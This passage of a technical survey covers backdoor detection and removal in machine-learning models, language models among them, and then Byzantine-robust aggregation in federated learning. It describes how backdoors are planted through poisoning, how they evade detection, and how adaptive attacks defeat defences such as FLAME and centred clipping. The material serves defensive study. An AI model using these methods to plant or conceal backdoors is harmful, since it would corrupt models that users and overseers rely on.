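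The second result holds even if the tester has the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models. These models learn over random features, meaning they pass each input through a layer of randomly chosen functions and train only a simple model on top. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution with a hidden pattern that no efficient test can distinguish from genuine randomness. For the best-known models of this type, the proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret direction from noisy measurements, is hard to solve.

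The second result rules out a test that would work on every kind of model. It doesn't show that backdoors in large language models are undetectable to someone with the weights, because training adjusts all the layers of these models, unlike those the result covers.

### Replies to the impossibility result

Both constructions require control over the model or the training process, which a malicious publisher has but a stranger who posts poisoned web pages does not. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this difference matters. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, labels some examples by that rule, and gets a model trained on them. If the backdoor works, training has learned the rule, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for anyone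 to learn from examples, the backdoor fails.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the secret was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn.

The proof does not cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the randomness, or who craft the poisoned inputs to fit the secret rule. It also concerns reconstructing a rule from known triggered inputs, which Kaneko explicitly distinguishes from detecting a backdoor. The company has never seen a triggered input, so it cannot use the proof until it obtains some from an incident.

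Another defence is to remove backdoors without looking for them. Goldwasser and Shafer (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that this is sometimes possible using only the model's outputs. For example, suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Instead of querying the model on x, the user picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query on its own is random, so a trigger in x does not survive. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is right at least 98% of the time, and repeating the process with new random numbers makes it more reliable.

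This works because the user knows how the correct answers to different questions relate to each other. The researchers' main result needs a looser condition of the same sort, that the true labels are close to a function dominated by a few wave-like patterns. Nobody knows of such a structure for answers to questions in ordinary language.

TrojAI tested methods for removing backdoors that come with no proof that they work. On street-sign classifiers, the best method that Reese and colleagues describe learned from similar models with known backdoors. It cut the attack success rate to 7% while keeping 96% accuracy. Removal was much harder in language models. In results from late 2024, the top-ranked entry left the attack success rate at 66%, compared with 76% for the organisers' example program. Another entry cut it to about 41%, but the models' scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell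 from 59% to 25%, the level of random guessing.

### How to word the result

"The model contains no backdoors" is a claim that none of these tests can support. If the company ran a scanner like Microsoft's on its base model and found nothing, an accurate report might read:

> The security team scanned the model files whose digests are listed below for short, fixed triggers that make the model produce a fixed text or insecure code. The team had the weights, but no clean reference model or training data. It found no working trigger in these files. In published tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, the method found 41 of 47 planted backdoors of these kinds and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Those tests did not include backdoors planted during pretraining. The team did not test for triggers based on meaning, for other harmful behaviours or for deliberate evasion of the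 scanner.

The result applies only to the files with those digests, so a compressed or fine-tuned copy needs its own test. The report should also give the scanner's version and settings so others can repeat the scan.

If a model behaves well on 10,000 randomly chosen ordinary prompts, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of such prompts cause bad behaviour. This result is useful for assessing faults that ordinary users might run into, but not for ruling out a secret trigger.

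A test's detection and false-alarm rates help show how much its result should change a reader's mind. Suppose that 1% of models from some source have backdoors, and that a test performs as well as the language model that read weight summaries, detecting 85% of backdoored models and wrongly flagging 2.2% of clean ones. A flagged model then has about a 28% chance of being backdoored, so it should be investigated before anyone accuses the publisher. For a model that passes, the chance falls from 1% to about 0.15%. This assumes that the backdoors are of the kind the test was built to find. If the test can't detect them, the chance after a clean result is still about 1%.

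## Choosing how a federated server combines updates

A federated server can't screen its clients' data, so its main protection is the aggregation rule it uses to combine their updates. Researchers have designed many robust rules that tolerate some Byzantine clients, which may send anything because they are malicious or faulty. Each rule relies on an assumption about what honest updates look like.

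### How one client can dominate an average

One extreme update can shift the plain average, (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ)/n, as the five-client example in the first section showed. To compare the average with other rules, suppose that ten clients each send a single number. Nine are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The tenth sends −50. The ten numbers add up to −41, so the average is −4.1 and the model moves in the wrong direction. The tenth client could have produced any other average, because nothing limits the size of its number.

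Many servers average the clients' updates, weighting each by the client's number of training examples. This suits honest clients with datasets of different sizes, but a malicious client can overstate how much data it has, and the server can't check.

### Limiting or discarding extreme values

Norm bounding limits the length of each update. The server replaces Δₖ with

Δₖ × min(1, τ/‖Δₖ‖)

and then averages as usual. Here τ is the limit and ‖Δₖ‖ is the length of the update, which for a single number is just its size. A limit of 1.5 leaves the honest numbers alone and shrinks −50 to −1.5, so the average is (9 − 1.5)/10 = 0.75. Each malicious client keeps some influence, and it adds up. Four clients sending −1.5 would exactly cancel six honest ones sending 1.0.

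The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately:

result[j] = median(Δ₁[j], …, Δₙ[j]).

In the example this is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the tenth client sent −5 million.

The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the other n − 2f. With f = 1, it drops −50 and 1.2, and the rest average 0.975. The server has to set f at least as high as the number of malicious clients. If a second client changed its number from 1.0 to −50, one −50 would remain after trimming and the average would be −5.4.

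Treating each parameter separately can discard useful updates when honest clients hold different kinds of data. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because each has learned something that the others' data doesn't contain. The average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), but the median of every parameter is 0, so using the median leaves the model unchanged.

The geometric median treats each update as a whole. It is the point v that minimises the total distance

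‖v − Δ₁‖ + … + ‖v − Δₙ‖.

Moving an update further from v in the same direction doesn't increase its effect on v, so a huge update has no extra influence. For single numbers, v is the ordinary median, 1.0, but for the three clients with different data it is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average. No exact formula exists for v, so the server approximates it in several steps.

### Looking for updates that agree

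Krum picks the single update that is closest to its neighbours. It gives each update the score

s(k) = the sum of ‖Δₖ − Δⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Δₖ,

and uses the update with the lowest score. With f = 1, each number in the example has seven neighbours. The three clients that sent 1.0 score 0.08 and the one that sent −50 scores more than 18,000, so the result is 1.0. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 9, it averages exactly the nine honest numbers. A related rule, Bulyan, uses Krum to select several candidates and then, for each parameter, averages only the values nearest the median.

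These rules are slow with many clients because the server has to compare every pair of updates. A thousand clients make 499,500 pairs, and each comparison covers every parameter in the model.

Centred clipping starts from a guess v, usually the previous round's result, and limits how far each client can pull away from it:

v + (1/n) × the sum of (Δₖ − v) × min(1, τ/‖Δₖ − v‖).

If v is 1.0 and τ is 0.5, the honest deviations cancel out, the malicious one counts as −0.5, and the result is 0.95. Choosing τ is difficult. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) gives an example in which every honest client sends 0 and the malicious ones send τ/2. The server starts from a guess of 0 and clips nothing, so the result shifts away from 0 even though the honest clients agree.

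In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proposed shuffling the updates, averaging them in groups of s, and applying a robust rule to the group averages. These averages resemble each other more than single updates do, so the rule is less likely to discard an honest client for having unusual data. But a malicious client contaminates its whole group's average. If one of ten clients is malicious, using groups of two raises the contaminated share of the rule's inputs from 10% to 20%.

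The table compares the rules. In it, d is the number of model parameters and f is the number of malicious clients. Most entries follow *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences.

| Rule | Byzantine clients tolerated | Server's work grows with | What the server must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | None | dn | Nothing |
| Norm bounding | No sharp limit; harm grows with each one | dn | A length limit |
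| Coordinate-wise median | Fewer than half | dn | Nothing |
| Trimmed mean | Fewer than half, and no more than it trims | dn log n | An upper limit on f |
| Krum and Multi-Krum | Fewer than half, with n at least 2f + 3 | dn² | An upper limit on f |
| Bulyan | Fewer than a quarter, with n at least 4f + 3 | dn² | An upper limit on f |
| Geometric median | Fewer than half | dn for each step | Nothing |
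| Centred clipping | Proved for up to 10% | dn | A radius that suits the honest updates |
| Bucketing | The other rule's limit divided by s | The other rule's work | The group size s |

A malicious client can still influence the result under a rule that tolerates it. For some rules, researchers have proved that the squared error is at most λ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own mean. The formulas in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* give λ as 0.84 for the trimmed mean, 5.1 for the geometric median and 6.75 for Krum when one client in ten is malicious. When four in ten are malicious, the values are 36, 36 and 18 respectively. These are worst-case limits, so actual errors may be much smaller. The limits all scale with how much the honest clients' updates differ, and a separate proof shows that no rule can avoid this dependence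 entirely.

### Using trusted data

FLTrust compares each client with the server instead of with the other clients. The server keeps a small, clean dataset and uses it to compute its own update, Δ₀, in every round. It then takes three steps:

1. Give each client a weight wₖ equal to the cosine of the angle between Δₖ and Δ₀, or zero if the cosine is negative.
2. Rescale every client's update to the length of Δ₀.
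3. Take the weighted average, (w₁Δ₁′ + … + wₙΔₙ′)/(w₁ + … + wₙ), where Δₖ′ is the rescaled update.

If the server's own number in the example is 1.0, the update of −50 has the opposite sign and gets no weight. The honest clients all get a weight of 1, and the result is 1.0. The server's work still grows with dn, and the server also has to do its own training. The method has no fixed limit on the number of malicious clients, since it doesn't rely on a majority.

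A trusted dataset can come from public data or a company's own volunteers instead of clients, and a few hundred examples can be enough, according to *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024). The objection in *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) that a trusted dataset violates the principle that a federated server stores no client data applies only if the data comes from clients. Unrepresentative data is a more serious weakness. An honest hospital that treats a disease missing from the server's dataset may send updates that point away from Δ₀ and so lose its influence.

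Yue and colleagues use trusted data to choose between robust aggregation rules. They run several rules in each round and keep the result that does best on 100 reference examples. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026), the server also trains the model on its own trusted data. It filters the clients' updates, takes their geometric median and clips the result, so that even a round with a malicious majority can do only limited damage.

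### Grouping clients and watching them over time

Other rules compare clients' updates with one another. FLAME groups updates by direction, keeps the majority group, limits the length of each update to the median length, and adds random noise to weaken any remaining backdoor. It assumes that honest clients resemble each other, so those with unusual data could lose influence. FoolsGold assumes nearly the opposite, that honest clients have varied data while an attacker's clients all push the model in the same direction. It adds up each client's updates over many rounds and reduces the weight of clients whose totals are too similar, which could include honest clients with nearly identical data.

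FLDetector checks whether each client's updates are consistent with its earlier ones. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how the server predicts a client's next update from its previous one and the recent changes to the shared model. The server then averages each client's prediction errors over several rounds and looks for a separate group of clients with high averages.

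A server may also know that certain clients are honest, perhaps because its owner runs them. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses at least two such clients to identify the honest group, even if that group is a minority. The server then needs no trusted data, but an attacker who takes over one of those known clients undermines the whole method.

### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

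Robust rules can make a model less accurate even if every client is honest, because they discard or shrink useful updates. The table shows the accuracy of models trained without any attack. The first column of results comes from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who gave the clients different kinds of data, and the second comes from Zhang, Yang and colleagues. The last two come from Karimireddy and colleagues, who gave the clients different digits and made some digits much rarer than others.

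| Rule | CIFAR-10, 1,000 clients | CIFAR-10, 20 clients | Uneven MNIST, 20 clients | Same, with buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% | 82.0% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | 81.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Geometric median | 84.6% | not tested | 82.6% | 97.3% |
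| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% | 62.1% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Krum | 46.9% | 73.5% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Centred clipping | not tested | not tested | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| FLTrust | not tested | 80.6% | not tested | not tested |

Krum does badly in the first test because it uses one client's update and discards the rest. Multi-Krum keeps most of the updates and loses almost nothing. The median lost only 2.4 points in the first test but about 20 in the second. One likely reason is that each client in the second test computed its update from a single small batch of data, so the honest updates were noisier. A team therefore can't rely on published figures for this loss and should measure it on its own task.

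Average accuracy can also hide a model's failure on less common classes. On the uneven digit data, Karimireddy and colleagues found that the models trained with Krum and the two medians had learned only the two or three most common digits. Grouping updates into buckets of two recovered much of the lost accuracy.

### The 2025 benchmark and newer comparisons

Designers of defences usually test them against a few attacks they choose themselves. Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using two training methods and both evenly and unevenly distributed data. The table shows averages for some of the rules. The last column covers attacks that poison clients' data, most of them backdoors, so lower is better.

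| Rule | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Accuracy under model poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% |
| Geometric median | 59.5% | 66.8% | 62.5% |
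| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% | 74.1% |
| Bucketing with Krum | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% |

Norm bounding gave good protection against general damage but almost none against backdoors, while Krum did the reverse. Several robust rules did worse than plain averaging on MNIST. Krum's low accuracy is partly due to the choice of attacks, one of which was designed specifically to defeat it. Bucketing did poorly, although Karimireddy and colleagues reported that it improved results. This may be because it was combined with Krum, since grouping raises the share of bad inputs and can push it above what Krum can tolerate.

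FLTrust had the best results in all three columns, but the conditions were favourable because the server's data had the same distribution as the clients'. It was also the least affected by uneven data. In one of the MNIST settings, its average accuracy under attack fell from 95.4% with evenly distributed data to 88.3% with uneven data, while the median's fell from 91.9% to 52.3% and FLAME's from 94.4% to 55.0%.

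Newer tests also show how much the results depend on the attack. In *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026), plain averaging reached about 93% accuracy on MNIST with 40% malicious clients, while the geometric median reached 88%. Plain averaging could hardly have done so well if that many clients had sent very large updates, so the attack was probably mild.

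*LiBRA* (2026) examined how often selection rules accept malicious updates. Bulyan accepted one in 24 of 90 rounds when the backdoor's trigger was a single pixel, and in 5 of 90 when it was nine pixels. Krum accepted none in either case. The researchers then replaced the distance between updates with a comparison based on the models' output scores. On CIFAR-10, in the configuration where this helped most, it cut the one-pixel backdoor's success rate against Bulyan from 52.8% to 10.2%. It also raised Krum's accuracy without reducing its robustness, although all the clients in these tests had similar data.

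### Attackers who know the rule

The tenth client could attack less crudely by sending 0.8 instead of −50. The trimmed mean would still be 0.975, and the update would look like an honest client's. An error of 0.025 hardly matters while the honest clients are pushing the model in the same direction. But late in training their updates average close to zero, and a small error in every round can keep the model from reaching its best parameters.

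One remedy is momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of only the latest one. Random differences between honest clients then partly cancel out, which makes a biased update easier to distinguish from honest ones. Karimireddy and colleagues found that combining momentum with bucketing helped against two attacks of this kind, while momentum alone was not enough. Attackers can also use momentum, and when Yue and colleagues tested an attack designed around it, centred clipping failed completely on all three of their tasks.

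Attackers can also copy an honest client's update. The copies give that client's data far too much influence, and filtering can't remove them because they are identical to a real update. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this attack with five malicious clients out of 25, where each honest client held only certain digits. Plain averaging still reached 92.7% accuracy, but the median fell to 64.3% and Krum to 37.3%. Using buckets of two raised the median to 78.6% and Krum to 53.2%.

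Yang and colleagues adapted attacks to particular defences. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, an earlier backdoor attack by 5% of the clients succeeded only 1% of the time against the FLAME defence. The adapted version succeeded 84% of the time, or 66% when the attackers knew neither the server's rule for combining updates nor the honest clients' updates. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed within about three percentage points of normal, so a routine test would have missed the attack. Against the FLDetector defence, an attack by 10% of the clients succeeded 99% of the time.

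They also reduced a model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66% to 11% with 10% malicious clients, despite centred clipping. However, the formula they give clips updates around zero instead of around the previous result, which makes it closer to norm bounding. On Fashion-MNIST, reducing the clipping radius from 10 to 0.1 lowered accuracy by three points without an attack, but raised the worst result with 20% malicious clients from 9% to 73%. On CIFAR-10, the model hardly learned anything with the smaller radius, even without an attack.

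The attackers in most of these experiments coordinate with each other, but Mouri and colleagues showed that they don't have to. In their experiment, 20% of the clients were malicious, and each used only its own data and the shared models it had received. On MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy by 79 points under FLAME, but by only about 12 under the median or Multi-Krum and 7 under FLTrust. A more elaborate defence can therefore do much worse than a simple one.

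FLTrust also performed poorly when Zhang, Yang and colleagues had malicious clients alternate between honest and poisoned updates, as a client might do to earn trust. With up to 10% of clients sending small biases, FLTrust's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 80.6% to 56.5%, while *EnCAgg* kept 81.0%. With up to 60%, FLTrust's accuracy fell to 20.2%, while *EnCAgg* stayed above 80%. However, *EnCAgg*'s designers ran these tests, and its reference clients were guaranteed to be honest.

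Choosing between several rules makes the attacker's task harder. Yue and colleagues' combined defences kept the average loss of accuracy well below ten points, even when 30–50% of clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, the version that used reference data took 1.33 seconds to combine updates, while Krum alone took 0.30. The researchers then designed an attack that did 5–15% more damage than earlier ones. All these results assume that the attacker controls a substantial share of the clients, which is much harder in a deployment with millions of phones.

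### Matching the rule to the deployment

Small groups of organisations have few rules for combining updates to choose from. With four clients, one of them an attacker, there are too few clients for Krum or Bulyan, and the trimmed mean is identical to the median. If two of the four are attackers, no robust rule can protect the group. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight rules on real medical data from groups of four and six hospitals or regions, and found that the number of clients isn't enough to determine which rule to use.

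One of six centres in a skin-lesion dataset held 53.4% of the training images. If the server weights the median by the amount of data, that centre alone determines the result, whether or not it is honest. Malkani repeated the training without that centre to separate the damage done by an attack from the loss of the centre's honest data. When the centre attacked, weighted rules of this kind lost 16 to 25 points of accuracy to the attack itself. Unweighted robust rules lost only 2 to 4 points to the attack, plus 7.5 to 10.4 points from the missing data. However, unweighted rules reduce the influence of whichever hospital sends the most unusual updates, and in two of the three datasets this tended to be one of the larger hospitals.

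The table lists suggested starting points. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on small images, so a team should test its chosen rule on its own task, without an attack and against an attacker who knows the rule.

| Clients | Their data | Trusted data on the server | Starting point | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four to six | Similar or different | No | Unweighted coordinate-wise or geometric median | Fails if half the clients attack; unusual clients lose influence |
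| Tens | Similar | No | Multi-Krum if backdoors are the main concern, otherwise the median | Updates shaped to pass the rule |
| Tens | Different | No | Geometric median or centred clipping, with momentum and buckets of two | Grouping can double the malicious share; the radius needs tuning |
| Up to hundreds | Similar or different | Yes, and representative | FLTrust, or several rules with the best result chosen on the trusted data | Small repeated biases; honest clients unlike the trusted data |
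| Thousands or more | Similar or different | No | Norm bounding with a plain average | Little protection against backdoors |
| Thousands or more | Similar or different | Yes, and representative | Norm bounding, with the trusted data used to check each new model | A backdoor whose trigger is missing from the trusted data |

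## What a federated server cannot prevent

An aggregation rule can use only what the server receives, which is a list of updates or sometimes just their sum. The server has no access to the data used to compute an update and cannot tell who controls a client. Several kinds of attack depend on these limits, and a better aggregation rule would not stop them.

### Honest clients that look like attackers

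Suppose 101 clients each hold one number and the model should learn the average. Fifty clients hold +1 and 51 hold −1, so the average is about −0.01. The median is −1, because the middle value has to be a number that a client sent. Krum and the geometric median also return −1. If a single client switches from −1 to +1, the median jumps to +1, while the average moves by only about 0.02.

Karimireddy and colleagues use a similar example to explain why robust rules did badly on their uneven digit data even without an attack. The median's accuracy was 80.4% on that data, compared with 97.7% on evenly distributed data. Larger batches would not have closed the gap. They reduce the random noise in each client's update, but the updates would still differ because the clients hold different digits.

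The copying attack described in the previous section exploits the same weakness. Krum's accuracy fell to 37.3% when clients held different digits but stayed at 90.4% when the data was evenly distributed. The latter is not far below the 93.2% for plain averaging, because clients with similar data send similar updates.

As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, which applies the rule to averages of small random groups. In the example above, about half of all pairs contain one +1 and one −1 and average 0, so the median of the pair averages is also 0. Averaging in groups of s clients cuts the variance between honest inputs to 1/s of its original value. Under the copying attack, grouping clients in pairs raised the geometric median's accuracy from 78.9% to 91.2%, close to that of plain averaging, but Krum still did much worse.

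Grouping reduces the problem but does not solve it. A hospital whose updates look unlike all the others may be attacking the model, or it may treat patients that no other hospital does. The server should ignore the updates in the first case and give them heavy weight in the second, but it cannot tell the two cases apart.

### How much error is unavoidable

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how much damage this ambiguity must cause. Let n be the number of clients and f the number of malicious ones. Each honest client i has a loss Lᵢ(θ), the average error on its data of a model with parameters θ. L(θ) is the average of these losses over the n − f honest clients. The gradient ∇Lᵢ(θ) shows how client i's loss changes with the parameters. Two numbers, G and B, limit how much the honest clients may differ. For every θ,

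average of ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇L(θ)‖²,

where the average is over the honest clients. G limits their disagreement at the best shared model, where ∇L is zero, and B limits how fast the disagreement grows away from it. Earlier theory used only G, which fails even for very simple problems. If one client's loss is θ²/2 and the other's doesn't depend on θ, their gradients are θ and 0. The average squared distance from the mean gradient is then θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² if θ is large enough.

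Suppose an algorithm guarantees a model whose loss L is within ε of the lowest possible value, whichever f clients are malicious. Allouah and colleagues proved that this requires

f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/(8μ)) × fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f).

Here μ is a lower bound on how sharply L curves upwards. The theorem covers smooth losses that curve upwards everywhere and assumes G is positive.

With n = 100 clients, f = 10 of them malicious, and B² = 2, the malicious share is 10%, below the required 1/4. The error is then at least (1/(8μ)) × 10G²/(100 − 4 × 10) = G²/(48μ). This minimum is six times as large with 20 malicious clients and 36 times as large with 24. With 25, no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the error. If B were zero, the system could tolerate up to 49 malicious clients.

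The proof uses three groups of clients. With the numbers above, groups A and C have ten clients each and group M has the other 80. The losses in A are lowest at some point z, while those in M and C are lowest at 0. The losses in A and C curve more sharply than those in M. Now consider two scenarios:

1. A and M are honest. C is malicious, but sends exactly the updates that its losses would produce.
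2. M and C are honest. A is malicious and does the same.

The server receives identical updates in both scenarios, so it must produce the same model. In scenario 2, the best model for the honest clients is 0. In scenario 1, it lies between 0 and z, and is z/2 if the losses in A curve eight times as sharply as those in M. The server's model is therefore wrong in at least one scenario, by an amount that grows with the square of the distance from 0 to z. G and B limit that distance as long as f/n is below 1/(2 + B²), but above that threshold z can be arbitrarily far from 0.

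Allouah and colleagues also saw aggregation rules fail in experiments where well under half of the clients were malicious. Ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and one to nine malicious clients sent updates with the sign reversed. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median all failed consistently once more than a quarter of clients were malicious, even though the server first mixed each update with its nearest neighbours. A team can't easily work out its own threshold because B depends on data the server never sees, and even the researchers had to estimate B with a heuristic in their own experiments.

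Large models can avoid part of this error. If a model has enough parameters to fit every honest client's data at once, all the honest gradients are zero at the same point, so G is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach that point exactly if the malicious share is small compared with 1/B². Honest updates increasingly agree as training goes on, which makes an attacker's update easier to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues consider such models typical of modern deep learning, but a small model on a phone may be unable to fit every user's data.

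When honest clients differ from one another, longer training can't remove all of the error. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) divides the final error into a part that shrinks with more computation and a part that never does. For a given aggregation rule, the permanent part is at least proportional to the differences between honest clients, multiplied by the square root of the malicious share. Halving that share lowers the minimum error by only about 29%. For the kind of loss that neural networks have, the paper's training methods match the theoretical limits apart from logarithmic factors, which leaves little room for a better algorithm. For losses that curve upwards everywhere, the gap between the methods and the limits is larger.

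### Poisoned data in place of false updates

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that in some systems poisoned data can do as much harm as false updates. If a client can steer the shared model to a chosen target by sending false updates, it can also get arbitrarily close to that target by training correctly on a made-up dataset. The attacker works out which local model would pull the shared one to the target, then labels enough examples to match that local model. Poisoning data doesn't require the attacker to tamper with the training software. Sending false updates does, so some researchers doubt that it is a realistic threat when trusted organisations own the clients' machines.

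The proof covers personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps its own model and training pulls that model towards a shared one. It assumes that the losses are convex, that the false updates converge, and that any client with enough data ends up with the model its data describe. Ordinary neural networks don't meet these conditions.

Where the result does apply, a server gains little by verifying clients' calculations, because an attacker can calculate correctly too. The attacker could even hand over the dataset for inspection. In content moderation, for example, honest people disagree about which words are abusive, so nobody could show that the labels were insincere. Farhadkhani and colleagues add that discarding such data as outliers could mean ignoring a minority's views. Their attack needed very few examples. A simple change to the training, capping each client's influence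 on the shared model, prevented attackers from moving it wherever they liked.

### Backdoors on inputs that honest clients never see

Planting a backdoor takes a much smaller change than moving the whole model. In the first section's example, the model was y = a + bx + c × flag, and the flag was always 0 in honest data. The gradient for c is proportional to the flag, so honest clients send 0 for c in every round.

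Suppose 100 clients take part in each round, one of them malicious, and the server limits the length of each update to 1. If the malicious client sends −1 for c and 0 for everything else, plain averaging lowers c by 0.01 per round. After 1,000 rounds c is −10 and the backdoor is complete, although no update was unusually long. If the attacker had changed b instead, the honest clients would have pushed it back as soon as the line stopped fitting their data.

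Taking the median would stop this attack, since 99 of the 100 clients send 0 for c. It would also stop an honest client from teaching the model about genuine flagged examples. In a neural network, most parameters serve many features, so honest updates to them vary and a small malicious change is harder to notice.

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) describes edge-case backdoors, which make a model fail on inputs that look easy but rarely occur in training or test data. The paper demonstrates them in image classification, character recognition, text prediction and sentiment analysis, though the attacker has to tune them carefully. One makes a model read positive tweets about a particular film director as negative. The paper also warns of serious consequences for fairness, presumably because rare inputs often come from a minority of users. In the reviews on the paper's NeurIPS page (2020), one reviewer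 objected that the experiments compared only two methods, Krum and the geometric median.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) studied a situation that was easier to defend, because honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack and training on those examples could correct the damage. According to *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022), Sun and colleagues found backdoors much less successful when a realistic number of malicious clients took part at random and the server limited the size of updates. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether any honest client holds the inputs the attacker has chosen.

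*Attack of the Tails* also makes two theoretical claims about backdoors. The first is that a model robust to backdoors must also be robust to adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that fool a finished model. A complete defence against backdoors would therefore have solved a major open problem as of 2020. The second is that a test is unlikely to detect a backdoor in a federated model if the test must run in a practical amount of time or relies on the model's outputs and gradients. Neither claim rules out a defence against one kind of backdoor, such as those triggered by small stickers.

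Wen and colleagues designed an attack that anticipates the honest updates of later rounds, to keep the backdoor from fading once the attacker stops taking part. In one experiment, 100 of 20,000 contributions were malicious, all of them in the first 500 rounds, and the server limited the size of every update. At the end of training the backdoor still worked 60% of the time, compared with 20% for an earlier attack. In a test on a sentiment classifier using the rare inputs from *Attack of the Tails*, with the attacker taking part in 100 consecutive rounds, the new attack raised the average success rate from 32% to 43%.

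Wen and colleagues tested their attack mainly against size limits because industrial systems widely use them. The attack shows that size limits alone are not enough, but the researchers report that it doesn't break other defences.

A certified defence doesn't depend on what updates look like. The server could apply Levine and Feizi's voting method to clients instead of examples, by permanently assigning each client to one of 20 groups and training a separate model with each group. One malicious client could then change only one model's vote. However, the guarantee is likely to be weakest on the inputs that edge-case backdoors use. Few honest clients have similar data, so the honest models may disagree, and one malicious client could reverse a vote of 8 to 7. The server also has to train 20 models, each with a twentieth of the clients.

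### Secure aggregation hides the updates

*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that reconstruct clients' private training data from their updates. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, two clients agree on a secret random number, say 7.3. One client adds it to its update of 0.2 and sends 7.5, and the other subtracts it from its update of 0.3 and sends −7.0. Neither message alone reveals an update, but together they add up to 0.5, the sum of the two updates.

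This also hides the information that robust rules need. In the previous section's example with ten clients, the server would learn that the updates add up to −41, but not that one client sent −50, so it couldn't compute a median, compare neighbours or shorten a long update.

### Proving that an update is small

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) uses such proofs to enforce a size limit on updates that the server can't read. The client first sends a commitment, which is data that fixes the update but hides it, and must then prove that each number in the update lies between −B and B.

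The proof relies on the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. Since B² − x² is negative if x is outside the limit, the client can find whole numbers that satisfy

B² = x² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²

only if x is within it. If B is 6 and x is 5, for example, 36 = 25 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 0. If x is 7, its square is already 49, and adding more squares can't bring the total down to 36. The client commits to the extra numbers and proves that the equation holds without revealing any of them. Replacing x² with the squared length of the whole update gives a limit on its length. Because the cryptography uses arithmetic that wraps around at a very large number, the client also has to prove that its numbers are too small to wrap.

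The system combines these proofs with secure aggregation in three rounds:

1. Each client encrypts its update with a new key and splits the key into shares for a committee of clients. It sends everything to the server with its proofs.
2. The server drops clients whose proofs fail. Committee members check their shares and report bad ones. Each report carries its own evidence, so a malicious member can't get an honest client excluded.
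3. The members add up their shares for the remaining clients. The server uses these totals to recover the sum of the keys, which decrypts only the sum of the updates.

The closest earlier system needed an estimated 9 to 13 rounds. Extra rounds are a problem with phones because a few drop out each time the server waits for replies. The table shows the computation required on a recent Apple processor.

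| Cost per round | About 1,000 numbers | About 16,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Client's time to make the proofs | 1.0 seconds | 14.9 seconds |
| Data each client sends | 166 KB | 660 KB |
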